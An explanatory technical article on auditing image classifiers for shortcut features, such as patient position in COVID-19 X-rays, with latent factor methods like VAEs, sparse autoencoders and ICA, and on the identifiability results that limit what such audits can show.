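# Detecting shortcut features in trained models with latent factor methods, and the limits set by identifiability

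## Shortcuts, latent factors and the three questions of an audit

In machine learning, a shortcut, or spurious feature, is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. For example, suppose a classifier, a model that assigns a label to each input, is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, the classifier can score well by recognising water. A classifier that does this will mislabel a gull in a forest.

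With latent factor methods, an auditor (whoever has to vouch for the model) can look for shortcuts that nobody has thought of in advance. These methods describe each photograph, or each internal state of the model, by a set of unobserved variables, the latent factors, which a person can inspect one at a time. If one factor tracks the scenery, the auditor has identified a possible shortcut. But many different sets of factors usually fit the same data equally well, and only some of those sets contain a factor for scenery. How far an auditor can trust the factors therefore depends on assumptions as much as on data.

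### Patient position as a shortcut for COVID-19

In 2020 several research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network in the same way on similar data. They used 408 images of COVID-19 patients, gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. Because the positive and negative cases came from different sources, any systematic difference between the sources separated the two classes perfectly. The researchers' department, the Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington, calls this worst-case confounding. The network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

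One of the differences was the patient's position in the frame. The shoulders tended to touch the upper border in the COVID-19 images and appeared slightly lower in the others. DeGrave and colleagues took an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 and moved the shoulder region to the top corners. The network's log odds for COVID-19 rose by 6.57, which multiplies the odds about 700-fold. They also moved 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size to the same place, and only about four had a larger effect. This test used one radiograph, but swapping the small "left" and "right" markers between two images gave an even larger shift.

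A core feature is one that the task is meant to depend on, in this case the cloudiness of the lungs. A nuisance factor is a source of variation that is irrelevant to the task, whether or not it correlates with the label. The patient's position is a nuisance factor in every collection of chest X-rays, but it becomes a shortcut only where it correlates with the diagnosis. It did so in the Spanish data too, so some of the performance that carried over to new hospitals may also have come from shortcuts, and a good score on outside data does not rule them out.

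Medicine has many similar cases. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that another COVID-19 model, trained on scans of patients lying down and standing up, learned to predict serious illness from the fact that a patient was lying down. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists other shortcuts, such as pen marks beside skin lesions and the chest drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that relies on the drain is detecting the treatment, so it is of little use for undiagnosed patients.

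Papers use the word "shortcut" differently. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls it a spurious correlation when an irrelevant feature is correlated with the label, and a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on that feature. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) calls the feature itself a shortcut, whether or not a model relies on it. This second usage is more convenient for an audit because it lets the model's behaviour be investigated separately.

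### From the linear factor model to autoencoders

The simplest latent factor model is linear:

$$x = Lz + n$$

Here $x$ is the observed data, such as the brightness of every pixel in an X-ray. The vector $z$ holds the latent factors, which are far fewer than the pixels, and $n$ is noise. Column $j$ of the matrix $L$ shows what one unit of factor $j$ adds to the image. Classical factor analysis assumes that the factors are uncorrelated and that each has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with variance one. Fitting $L$ and $z$ to many images at once is matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of data, $X$, by the product $LZ$ of two smaller tables.

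A patient's position shows why linearity is a serious restriction. Moving the shoulders upwards does not add a fixed pattern to the pixels, so no single column of $L$ can represent it. The variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the matrix with a neural network. Its decoder turns a short vector $z$ into an image. Its encoder goes the other way and turns an image $x$ into a distribution over $z$, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, give the objective as a quantity to maximise. With the sign reversed, training minimises the loss

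$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;+\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term measures reconstruction. One draws $z$ from the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$, decodes it, and asks how probable the original image is under the result; with Gaussian noise of fixed size this is the squared error between image and reconstruction, up to constants. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image strays from a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. It works out as

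$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A coordinate that carries no information about the image has $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$, and adds no penalty to the loss. A small $\sigma_j$ or a mean far from zero does add a penalty, and lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that penalty.

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary VAE. The beta-VAE sets $\beta$ higher, which pushes the coordinates harder towards independence but makes reconstructions blurrier. Wang and colleagues report that larger values tend to give more cleanly separated factors. Müller and colleagues note that when $\beta$ is too high, some coordinates stop carrying information and the remaining ones mix several factors again. To learn what a coordinate stands for, one makes a latent traversal, which means changing that coordinate while holding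 the others fixed, decoding, and looking at what changes in the picture.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the inside of a model instead of on its inputs. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activation $h$. An SAE rewrites that activation as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L}(h) = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

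The left-hand equation is the encoder. $W_e$ and $b_e$ are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary, which usually has several times as many directions as $h$ has entries, and $b_d$ is another learned offset. The vector $z$ is the sparse code, which measures how strongly each direction is present. In the loss, the squared error keeps the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ close to the real one, while the penalty with weight $\lambda$ pushes most of the code to zero. The columns of $D$ must stay at a fixed length during training, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of the code.

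Apart from the offset $b_d$, the equation $\hat{h} = Dz + b_d$ is the same linear factor model, applied to activations and with sparse factors instead of Gaussian ones. Ideally, one direction is active when, and only when, there is water in the background.

### Disentanglement and identifiability

That hope has a name. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates follows one true factor and no other. Write $z_1, \dots, z_d$ for the true factors and $\hat{z}_1, \dots, \hat{z}_d$ for the learned coordinates. Disentanglement then means that

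$$\hat{z}_j = g_j\big(z_{\pi(j)}\big) \quad \text{for every } j,$$

where $\pi$ is some reordering of the factors and each $g_j$ is an invertible function of one variable. The order and the units do not matter. A coordinate that rises when the patient sits lower is as good as one that falls.

Whether a method can be expected to reach such a representation is a question of identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define it for a family of distributions $P_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$. The family is identifiable if two settings that produce the same distribution of data must be the same setting:

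$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

In practice, researchers relax the right-hand side to "equal up to harmless changes", such as changes in the order and scale of the factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate a failure of identifiability with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, as does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. Neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can distinguish the two cases.

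Classical factor analysis has the same defect, and there it bears directly on the search for shortcuts. Suppose the true factors are position $z_1$ and lung cloudiness $z_2$, independent and Gaussian with variance one. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These are also independent and Gaussian with variance one. In matrix form, $u = Qz$ for a rotation or reflection $Q$. Since $Lz = (LQ^\top)(Qz)$, the model with factors $u$ and matrix $LQ^\top$ gives exactly the same distribution of images. But neither $u_1$ nor $u_2$ represents position alone. An auditor who got this solution would see two factors, each half anatomy and half position, and might well conclude that the data contain no clean shortcut.

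Resolving this ambiguity requires an inductive bias, an assumption that favours one explanation among those that fit equally well. Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear model but assumes that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, which is enough to remove the rotation. For general nonlinear models, independence is not enough, and theorems rule out recovery from unlabelled data without further assumptions. A weaker result, block-identifiability, is sometimes available and sufficient. It means that a group of factors can be recovered as a whole, separated from the rest but not from each other, so that $\hat{z}_B = g(z_B)$ for a block $B$. An auditor could then know that a block contains only nuisance factors without knowing which coordinate is posture and which is exposure.

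Shortcuts make all of this harder. Wang and colleagues note that the usual definitions of disentanglement assume independent underlying factors, although some later work drops that assumption. But a shortcut predicts the same label as the core feature, so the two will normally be correlated. The beta-VAE's preference for independent coordinates therefore conflicts with the correlation that the auditor is looking for.

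### The test datasets and worst-group accuracy

To test a method, researchers need data in which they already know the shortcut, and they often use four image collections. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They also chose the pairing of hair colour and gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues coloured the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The fourth collection, skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), contains a shortcut that nobody planted. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, describe plasters and coloured patches that appear only beside harmless lesions.

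| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Correlation in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | background matches the bird in 95% of 4,795 images; 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 1,387 blond men among 162,770 faces |
| Coloured MNIST | low digit (0–4) or high digit (5–9) | red or green colour | colour matches the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, but in 10% of the test set |
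| ISIC | benign or malignant lesion | plaster or coloured patch | patches in about half of 19,372 benign images and in none of 2,282 malignant ones |

Average accuracy hides the problem. A rule that looked only at the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split the data into groups, one for each combination of label $y$ and spurious attribute $a$, and report the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

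$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{(y,a)} \; P\big(f(x) = y \mid y, a\big)$$

In their experiments, standard training reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but only 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%, and 41.1% is below chance. Later methods do far better. A comparison in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists a 2024 method with worst-group accuracies of 93.5% and 92.0% on the two datasets. That method uses group labels, which require someone to have already identified the shortcut, so an auditor who is still searching for it does not have them.

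In Coloured MNIST, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that identified every digit correctly would score only 75%, and colour is the better predictor in training. Standard training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, close to what colour alone would give. The two training sets are examples of environments, which are parts of the data that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation, as data from two hospitals might. More than one dataset goes by the name Coloured MNIST, and results do not carry over between versions. Müller and colleagues use a version with five colours, in which 99.5% of the digits get the colour of their group.

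ISIC fits the scheme less well. It contains no malignant lesion with a patch, so the most interesting group is empty and has no accuracy to report. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which still uses all four collections or variants of them, instead scores ISIC by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The evidence of harm is also weaker. Rieger and colleagues' standard network scored 0.93 on all test images and 0.87 on those without patches, but a network they trained without any patch images dropped almost as much, from 0.93 to 0.88. The images with patches therefore seem to be easier for reasons other than the shortcut. The evidence that the standard network uses the patches comes mainly from heatmaps of where in the image its decision came from.

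### Three separate questions

An auditor who wants to report a shortcut has to answer three questions:

1. Has the method found the factor? Some learned coordinate or direction must follow, say, patient position, and preferably nothing else.
2. Does the model rely on it? Changing the factor while everything else stays the same must change the model's output.
3. Is it a shortcut? The factor must lie outside what the task is about.

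Each question needs its own evidence. Müller and colleagues trained a beta-VAE on the same combination of COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues had used. Traversing the coordinate that best separated the two diagnoses, out of 32, showed that it encoded how the patient's chest was positioned in the frame. This is a success for the method, but the procedure uses only images and labels, not the classifier under suspicion. A correlation between a factor and the label is, in their words, "a necessary, but not sufficient requirement for a shortcut". It shows that a shortcut was available, which a particular classifier may or may not have used.

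An SAE comes closer to showing what the audited model relies on, because its dictionary is learned from that model's own activations. But it shows only that the model encodes a feature, meaning that the feature can be read from the activations. A model relies on a feature if changing the feature changes the output, and a network can encode information that has no effect on its output. Distinguishing reliance from encoding requires an intervention, such as moving the shoulders in the X-ray.

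Doubt about what a factor represents also makes the test of reliance unreliable. In Müller and colleagues' traversal, the appearance of the lungs changed along with the position of the chest. If a classifier's diagnosis changed on such images, either could be the cause. Failing to find a shortcut also doesn't show that the model has none. When the same researchers made heatmaps for a standard classifier on CelebA, the maps highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, but none of them revealed gender.

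Even if the factor is clean and the model relies on it, that reliance is not in itself a fault, since a good COVID-19 detector relies on cloudy lungs. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, which can't be determined from any statistic of the images and labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with the bird photographs. If the aim were to classify them by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own features would be spurious, even though the photographs and labels were the same.

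Real cases can be less clear-cut. DeGrave, speaking to the Allen School, described a system that infers from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and so predicts a higher risk of COVID-19. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se", since the disease was more common in older patients. Age is arguably a legitimate feature if a hospital only wants the best forecast of who is infected. But a physician who takes the output as evidence from the lungs, and then also allows for the patient's age, counts age twice.

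## Why unlabelled data cannot settle which factors are the true ones

For general nonlinear models, there are proofs that no method is guaranteed to find the true factors from unlabelled data, however many X-rays an auditor has. "Unlabelled" here means that nobody has recorded the values of the factors themselves, such as where each patient sat in the frame. The images may still come with diagnoses.

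### Rotated factors and the apparent use of a shortcut

Let $c$ be a core feature, such as the cloudiness of the lungs, and $s$ a shortcut, such as the patient's position. Suppose for now that they are independent and that each has a standard Gaussian distribution. The 45-degree mixtures that classical factor analysis cannot rule out are then

$$z_1 = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c-s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

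The mixed factors fit the images exactly as well as $c$ and $s$ do, because the joint density of the two Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, which the mixing preserves.

Now take a model under audit whose output is $2s$. It relies on the patient's position and on nothing else. But $s = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so in the new coordinates the output is

$$2s = \sqrt{2}\,z_1 - \sqrt{2}\,z_2$$

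and the model seems to use both latents equally. A blameless model with output $2c$ becomes $\sqrt{2}\,z_1 + \sqrt{2}\,z_2$. The two formulas differ in one sign. An auditor who ranks latents by the size of their weights would write the same report about a model that uses only the shortcut and a model that never touches it.

The same argument works for any angle, not just 45 degrees. If the axes turn by an angle $\theta$, the weights on the two latents are $2\sin\theta$ and $2\cos\theta$, so the choice of angle can divide the credit between them in any proportion. The squares of the weights always add up to 4, so the images determine how strongly the output varies with the two factors together, but not how to split that variation between them. Editing the image directly, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they moved the shoulders, avoids the problem, but only for a feature that somebody has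 already thought of.

Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the ambiguity by counting unknowns and constraints. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution. With ten factors and ten observed variables, the mixing matrix has 100 unknown entries, but the data provide only 55 distinct variances and covariances.

If $c$ and $s$ are instead independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the data points fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner and makes the coordinates dependent, since $z_2$ must be zero whenever $z_1$ takes its largest value. An algorithm can detect this dependence and undo the rotation, which is essentially what ICA does. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact condition: linear mixing is identifiable up to order and scale if at most one of the independent factors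 is Gaussian.

### Nonlinear mixing and the Darmois construction

Position does not mix linearly with the rest of an X-ray, so an auditor of images needs the more general model $x = f(z)$, where $f$ can be any smooth, invertible function. In this model, independence is not enough to identify the factors, even if they are non-Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that without restrictions on the mixing function, there are always infinitely many ways to turn the data into independent components, and these differ by more than harmless changes of order and scale.

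The core of the argument is older. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace it to a construction that the statistician Georges Darmois published in 1952. Take two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, keep the first as it is, and replace the second by

$$y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

For example, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of exactly the same height. Tall people weigh more on average, but at every height the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and percentile together determine weight, so this independent pair carries the same information as height and weight.

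This works even if height is not a true factor. We can start from almost any smooth function of the data, including a blend of position and cloudiness, and compute a second component that is independent of it. We can then easily stretch each component to give it any distribution we want. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that this can reproduce the exact distributions of the original factors without recovering the factors, so non-Gaussianity no longer helps to identify them.

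With more than two variables, one repeats the step, taking each variable's percentile given all the earlier ones. Gresele and colleagues point out that the order of the variables is arbitrary and that a different order gives a different solution. They also note that the construction produces independent components even when the true factors were dependent. So if a method returns independent factors, their independence is not evidence that they generated the images.

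Hyvärinen and Pajunen also showed that, with two factors, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally, and some further assumptions hold. Later papers restrict the mixing function in other ways, as *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) does, or use extra data, such as the second view of the same factors in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019).

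### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, carried the argument over to VAEs and their relatives. Their theorem starts from $d > 1$ independent factors, with a density that is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. There are then infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although

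$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every new coordinate depends on every old factor, so the entanglement is complete.

The proof builds such a function by disguising a rotation:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has this percentile in a standard Gaussian distribution.
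3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. The distribution stays the same, as in the example with $c$ and $s$.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, so that each coordinate gets back its original distribution.

Suppose $c$ and $s$ are uniform between 0 and 1, a case that linear ICA could have handled. An image with $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$ has Gaussian values of 1.28 and 0. The 45-degree mixing turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives the new coordinates 0.82 and 0.82. If the patient moves so that $s$ becomes 0.9 while the lungs stay the same, both new coordinates change, to 0.97 and 0.50, even though only the shortcut changed.

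The entangled coordinates $\hat{z} = f(z)$ can be given their own decoder, which computes $f^{-1}(\hat{z})$ and then applies the true decoder. The two models produce identical distributions of images, but a representation that is disentangled with respect to one must be entangled with respect to the other. A method that uses only images therefore cannot determine which model is the true one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that more data do not help. They contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible answer as the data grow. Because the usual VAE assumes Gaussian latents from the start, only the third step of the proof is needed, and the problem is the old one of factor rotation.

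The theorem shows that an entangled twin exists, but not which twin a training run will reach. The entangled decoder has to undo $f$ as well as map the factors to the data, so training may well favour a simpler one. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. But they insist that the method must prefer some solutions to others, and that the preferred solution must be the true one for the data at hand.

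Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, mention one such bias, which other researchers had found in the ordinary VAE. The VAE's encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately, and this favours axes similar to those of principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the data vary along them. In practice, this breaks the rotational symmetry. Whether the favoured axes are the true ones depends on the data, and this matters a good deal once the factors are correlated.

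The theorem covers only product priors, and Locatello and colleagues only expected that it would extend to others. According to Gresele and colleagues, the Darmois construction shows that when the images are independent draws, no unconditional prior on the latents is enough by itself for identifiability, whether or not it is a product. This result does not cover priors that change with something the auditor has observed, such as the hospital or the time of the scan.

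### Twelve thousand trained models

Since the theorem permits success in practice, Locatello and colleagues also checked how often it occurred. They took six variants of the VAE that were state of the art in 2019, including the beta-VAE. Each adds a term to the loss that limits how much information the latents carry or discourages dependence between them. They trained every variant at six strengths of this term, with 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its starting weights), on seven image collections, for a total of 12,600 models. All had the same architecture and ten latent coordinates. The images were simple, such as a single shape on a plain or noisy background, and the researchers knew the value of every factor, so they could score each model for disentanglement. One of their six scores measures how much more information the best coordinate carries about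 a factor than the second-best does.

On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed. Two auditors who applied the same method to the same images could therefore get factors of quite different quality just because they used different seeds.

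This would be tolerable if an auditor could recognise the lucky runs, but Locatello and colleagues found no clear relation between disentanglement and the quantities available without factor labels, including the reconstruction error and the Kullback–Leibler term. They then tried choosing settings on data with known factors and reusing them elsewhere. They counted how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model, which a blind choice would do about half the time.

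| Where the chosen setting was reused | At least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% |

The bottom two rows cover the situation of an auditor with a new archive of X-rays, who will be in one or the other. Even there, the procedure selects only a setting, and the choice of seed is still left to chance.

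During training, a VAE's decoder receives values sampled from the encoder's distribution, but auditors usually look at the means. The study found that as the independence penalties grew stronger, the sampled values became less dependent on each other, while the means generally became more dependent. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly. A strong independence penalty therefore does not guarantee that the means are even uncorrelated.

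These results are several years old and come from small, toy-like images. The researchers fixed the range of settings in advance, so some methods might have done better with other settings. The lasting practical lesson is that choosing a model requires some information about the factors. The test also favoured the methods in one respect, because shortcuts do not vary independently of other factors, while the factors in the field's standard datasets do, as Träuble and colleagues observe.

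### Why correlated factors favour an entangled answer

When the true factors are independent, the true solution fits the data at least as well as any other, but when they are correlated, an entangled solution fits better. Träuble and colleagues prove the correlated case for latent-variable models with a fixed prior that treats the latents as independent, such as the standard Gaussian prior of a VAE. Suppose that the true factors are dependent, so that $p^*(c,s) \neq p^*(c)\,p^*(s)$, and that some smooth function with a smooth inverse turns them into variables with the model's prior distribution. Then the model can match the true distribution of the data only if its latents are entangled.

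If a model of the bird photographs has an independent prior, with one coordinate for the bird and another for the background, it draws the two independently when it generates images. It therefore puts waterbirds on land far more often than they appear there in the training set. To match the data, the model has to make bird and background correlated. Because the prior keeps the coordinates independent, the model can only do this by changing what the coordinates represent, so that at least one of them affects both bird and background.

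The proof makes this exact. If each latent follows one factor, then the independence of the latents carries over, and the model generates factors with some product distribution $q(c)\,q(s)$. Its expected log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by

$$D_{KL}\big(p^*(c,s)\,\|\,q(c)\,q(s)\big) > 0$$

which cannot be zero, because a product never equals a distribution that is not one. An entangled model can close the gap completely. The smallest gap that a disentangled model can reach is the mutual information between the factors. For two Gaussian factors with correlation $\rho$ it equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$, which at $\rho = 0.8$ is about 0.51 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) per image. Over a thousand images, the entangled model is some 500 nats ahead. More data make the preference for the wrong answer firmer.

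The proposition has limits. It compares likelihoods, but a VAE maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, often with penalties added, and other biases can outweigh a difference of half a nat per image. It also requires factors that a smooth function can map onto the latents, so it does not strictly cover a pen mark that is either present or absent. Finally, it does not apply to a model whose prior allows correlation, though such a model still faces the wider problem of identifiability.

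### A worked example with correlation 0.8

Suppose $c$ and $s$ are Gaussian with variance one and correlation 0.8. One pair of independent standard Gaussian latents is

$$z_1 = c, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s - 0.8\,c}{0.6}$$

The second latent is the part of the shortcut that the core feature does not predict, rescaled to variance one. This is the Darmois construction again, with Gaussian values in place of percentiles. Solving for the shortcut gives

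$$s = 0.8\,z_1 + 0.6\,z_2$$

If a model's output is simply $s$, the auditor finds a weight of 0.8 on the first latent and 0.6 on the second, so the first accounts for 64% of the variance in the output. The auditor then interprets the latents by comparing them with a few images in which the lungs and the position are known. The first latent matches cloudiness perfectly. The second is unrelated to cloudiness and has a correlation of 0.6 with position. The model ignores the lungs, but the auditor would naturally conclude that it relies mostly on them and a little on position.

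A latent traversal would suggest that something is wrong. Raising $z_1$ by one unit while holding $z_2$ fixed raises $c$ by 1 and $s$ by 0.8, so the decoded patient moves in the frame as the lungs cloud over. But as with the similar mixture in Müller and colleagues' COVID-19 traversal, the auditor cannot tell from this which of the two changes the model responds to.

Starting from the shortcut instead gives latents $s$ and $(c - 0.8\,s)/0.6$, which fit the data equally well. The model that uses only the shortcut now looks exactly as it should. But a sound model, with output $c$, seems to get 64% of its variance from the shortcut, and the auditor raises a false alarm. A third solution takes the sum and the difference of the two factors, each rescaled to variance one:

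$$z_1 = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt{3.6}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c-s}{\sqrt{0.4}}$$

The table gives the share of the output's variance that seems to come from each latent.

| Independent latents (first / second) | Model that uses only the shortcut | Model that uses only the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| core feature / rest of the shortcut | 64% / 36% | 100% / 0% |
| shortcut / rest of the core feature | 100% / 0% | 64% / 36% |
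| sum / difference | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |

In the bottom row, the good and bad models have the same shares, and only the sign of the weight on the difference distinguishes them. This row matters most because it resembles how trained VAEs behave in practice.

### What trained models do with correlated factors

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on data to which they had added correlations. Of these, 2,880 were unsupervised and 1,380 were weakly supervised with pairs of images. The unsupervised models used the same six methods as the 2019 study, with six settings per method and five seeds per setting, which gives 180 models for every version of the data. The images came from three standard collections with known factors. In each correlated version, the researchers linked one pair of factors and left the others uniform. With the two linked factors rescaled to a common range, the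 probability of a difference between them fell off along a Gaussian curve of width $\sigma$, so a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. They used widths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, along with a version without correlation. If the factors are treated as continuous, these widths correspond to correlations of very roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15. Bird and background are more strongly correlated in Waterbirds than the linked factors are in any of these versions.

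To measure entanglement, the researchers trained decision trees to predict each factor from the latents and noted which latents mattered for which factor. They then raised a threshold step by step, discarding the links that fell below it. The score for two factors is the threshold at which they stop being connected through shared latents, so a high score means they are hard to separate. The table shows the average score for the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets.

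| Images and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| Shapes3D: object colour and size | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.28 (0.07) | – | – |
| Shapes3D: object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 (0.10) | 0.23 (0.09) | – | – |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
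| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect is large on Shapes3D, a collection of rendered objects in a room, and small on the other two datasets. A second version of the score, based on mutual information, rises more clearly for dSprites, from 0.14 without correlation to 0.34 at the strongest correlation. For the robot arm it rises only from 0.49 to 0.54, so the methods had trouble separating those two movements whether or not they were correlated.

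Weak correlation did little harm anywhere, which fits the size of the likelihood gap. By the Gaussian formula, a disentangled model loses about 0.01 nats of log-likelihood per image when the correlation is 0.15, and about 0.09 when it is 0.4. The biases of the methods can apparently offset the first loss but not always the second.

In strongly correlated Shapes3D data, latent traversals showed that two latents typically entangled size and viewing angle. One changed both factors together along the main line of the correlation, and the other followed the narrow direction across it. These correspond to the sum and difference in the worked example. The second latent is easy to overlook because a full traversal of it often covers only the small spread of the training data around the line.

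A model can have a good overall disentanglement score and still mix up two correlated factors. The model that Träuble and colleagues used to illustrate the problem had the best score of all 180 in its group. It had separated the uncorrelated factors well, and averaging over all factors hid the one pair it had mixed up. They cite this as an objection to an earlier, smaller experiment on faces, which had concluded from such a score that one of the six methods could disentangle correlated factors. The average is the wrong number for an auditor to look at, because the pair that matters is the one most likely to be entangled.

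All of this evidence comes from synthetic or laboratory images with one linearly correlated pair of factors at a time. Träuble and colleagues think the linear case captures most of the relevant effects, but they do not extend their conclusions to strongly nonlinear correlations.

The models still encoded the information, though. The researchers gave the same Shapes3D model images of objects whose size and viewing angle never occurred together in training, and it reconstructed them. In the plane of the two entangled latents, the training images formed a slanted grid, with lines of equal size and lines of equal angle, and the new images fell on an extension of that grid. The two latents together encoded both factors, but their axes were not aligned with size and angle. In this case, as few as 100 images with known factor values were enough to largely correct the alignment.

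## Choosing the assumptions or extra data that make factors recoverable

Images alone don't determine the factors, so an auditor has to add an assumption about the factors or how they form the image, or use extra information recorded alongside the image. These options differ in whether they recover individual factors or only a block of factors, and in whether the auditor would notice a false assumption.

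### Independent non-Gaussian factors with linear mixing

Linear ICA, the oldest option, needs no extra data. It recovers every factor up to order, sign and scale if the factors are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the mixing is linear. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Darmois and Skitovich proved this result in the 1950s, and a 1994 paper by Pierre Comon made it well known.

By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, more Gaussian than the variables themselves. ICA therefore searches for the least Gaussian combinations of the data. One measure is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. If the core feature $c$ and the shortcut $s$ are independent and uniform with variance one, the combination $c\cos\theta + s\sin\theta$ has an excess kurtosis of

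$$-1.2\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$$

For two independent uniform factors with equal variance, excess kurtosis is −1.2 along either true axis and −0.6 halfway between them. For nearly Gaussian factors, it barely changes with direction, so the estimated axes will shift from one sample of the data to the next.

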